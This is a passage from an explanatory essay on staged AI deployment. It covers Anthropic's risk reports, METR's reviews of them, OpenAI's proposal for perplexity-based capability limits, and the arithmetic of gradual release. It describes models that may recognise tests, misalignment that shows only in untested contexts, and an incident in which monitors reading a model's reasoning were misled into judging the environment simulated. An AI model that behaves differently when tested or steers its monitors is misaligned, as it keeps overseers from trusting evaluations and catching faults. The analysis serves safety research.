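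A formal bound would make this dependence explicit. Anthropic instead lists limitations that correspond closely to the assumptions behind SafeOpt. Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which would break any limit on how fast safety can change. Models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make the readings wrong in a way that noise doesn't explain. Misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, so a model could be safe at every tested point and unsafe between them. Because these possibilities remain open, "low" is a considered judgement without a confidence bound or a failure allowance δ.

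Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to ai.rud.is, the August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier relevant to chemical and biological risk. Such a classifier is a program that screens a model's use. A backup policy that worked in testing provides no protection if it has since stopped working.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version of the report made them think Anthropic's monitoring was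 weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but did neither.

A record of harmless use becomes weaker evidence of safety as models become more capable. In an invented example, a model has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, a misaligned model has a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and safeguards stop half of the attempts. The risk is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000. If a later model is more capable, so that the 1 per cent chance becomes 50 per cent, the risk rises to 5 per cent even though alignment and safeguards are just as good. The first model's record is almost no evidence about this higher risk, because that model may have been harmless only because it wasn't capable of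 causing a catastrophe.

A developer who relies on limited capability therefore has to notice when the limit no longer holds. METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low" for risk from automated research. METR then reviewed the August version with much more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress near the threshold, where Anthropic most needed to measure it.

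### Agreed limits on capability

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies raise AI capability itself in stages. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using *perplexity* as a shared measure, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

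In an essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, backed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026), they also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, but they named no outside body to verify compliance.

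The proposal has the same structure as staged exploration, since its limit is the current edge of the safe region and safeguards are the condition for moving it. However, SafeOpt measures safety at each setting, while perplexity shows only what the current setting is, so the proposal still needs a separate test of whether safeguards are adequate. METR's reviews show how hard it is to provide one.

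Perplexity is also an incomplete measure. OpenAI measures it after *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict text, and before *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's data and released Anthropic's own, but objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. In figures that The Rupture Brief takes from his article, GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining score but score 127 and 142.5 on an internal Anthropic index of capability.

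The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that at a fixed perplexity, the capability of models with downloadable weights still rose about half as fast as that of the best such models overall (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov doubts anyone can assume the same for closed models, but if it held, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

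Babb and colleagues avoided this problem in their cancer trial by fixing the doses of two drugs while they raised the third. A limit on perplexity would need a similar limit on later training, or a direct measure of the finished model's abilities. It would also need a common scale, since each company currently measures perplexity on its own private code. Kaplan's article raises the possibility of placing outside evaluators inside companies, where they could at least check the numbers.

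### The case for stages without a formal bound

A developer who cannot prove that the next release is safe can still give it to a small group of users first, which limits the harm it does before anyone notices a fault. Suppose an agent deletes something important once in 10,000 tasks, and its developer needs two days to notice and correct this. If each user assigns ten tasks a day, the agent will make about two such deletions in that time with 1,000 users, and about 2,000 with a million. This argument doesn't depend on a Lipschitz constant, a norm bound or a prior.

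A small release also produces evidence that tests cannot, because in real use there is no simulation for the agent to recognise, and users bring tasks that the developer never thought of. The developer can increase permissions just as gradually, first letting the agent only propose actions, then letting it act with a person's approval, and finally letting it act alone. Rejected proposals count as violations that harmed nobody, so the developer can measure violations before the agent can do damage. This measurement is imperfect because people who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them carefully.

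Each stage works best with a monitor that can stop an action before it takes effect. When Anthropic tested monitors against its security incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the classifiers in a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. This suggests that an agent's own explanations are a weak basis for giving it more freedom.

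Small releases are much worse at revealing rare faults. If the agent fails once in 100 million tasks, the first failure would take about 27 years on average to appear among the 1,000 users, but only about ten days among a million. A first stage without failures therefore does not justify skipping the later stages or switching off monitoring. Staged release also helps only while the developer can reverse it. A company can withdraw a permission or replace a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights people have downloaded.
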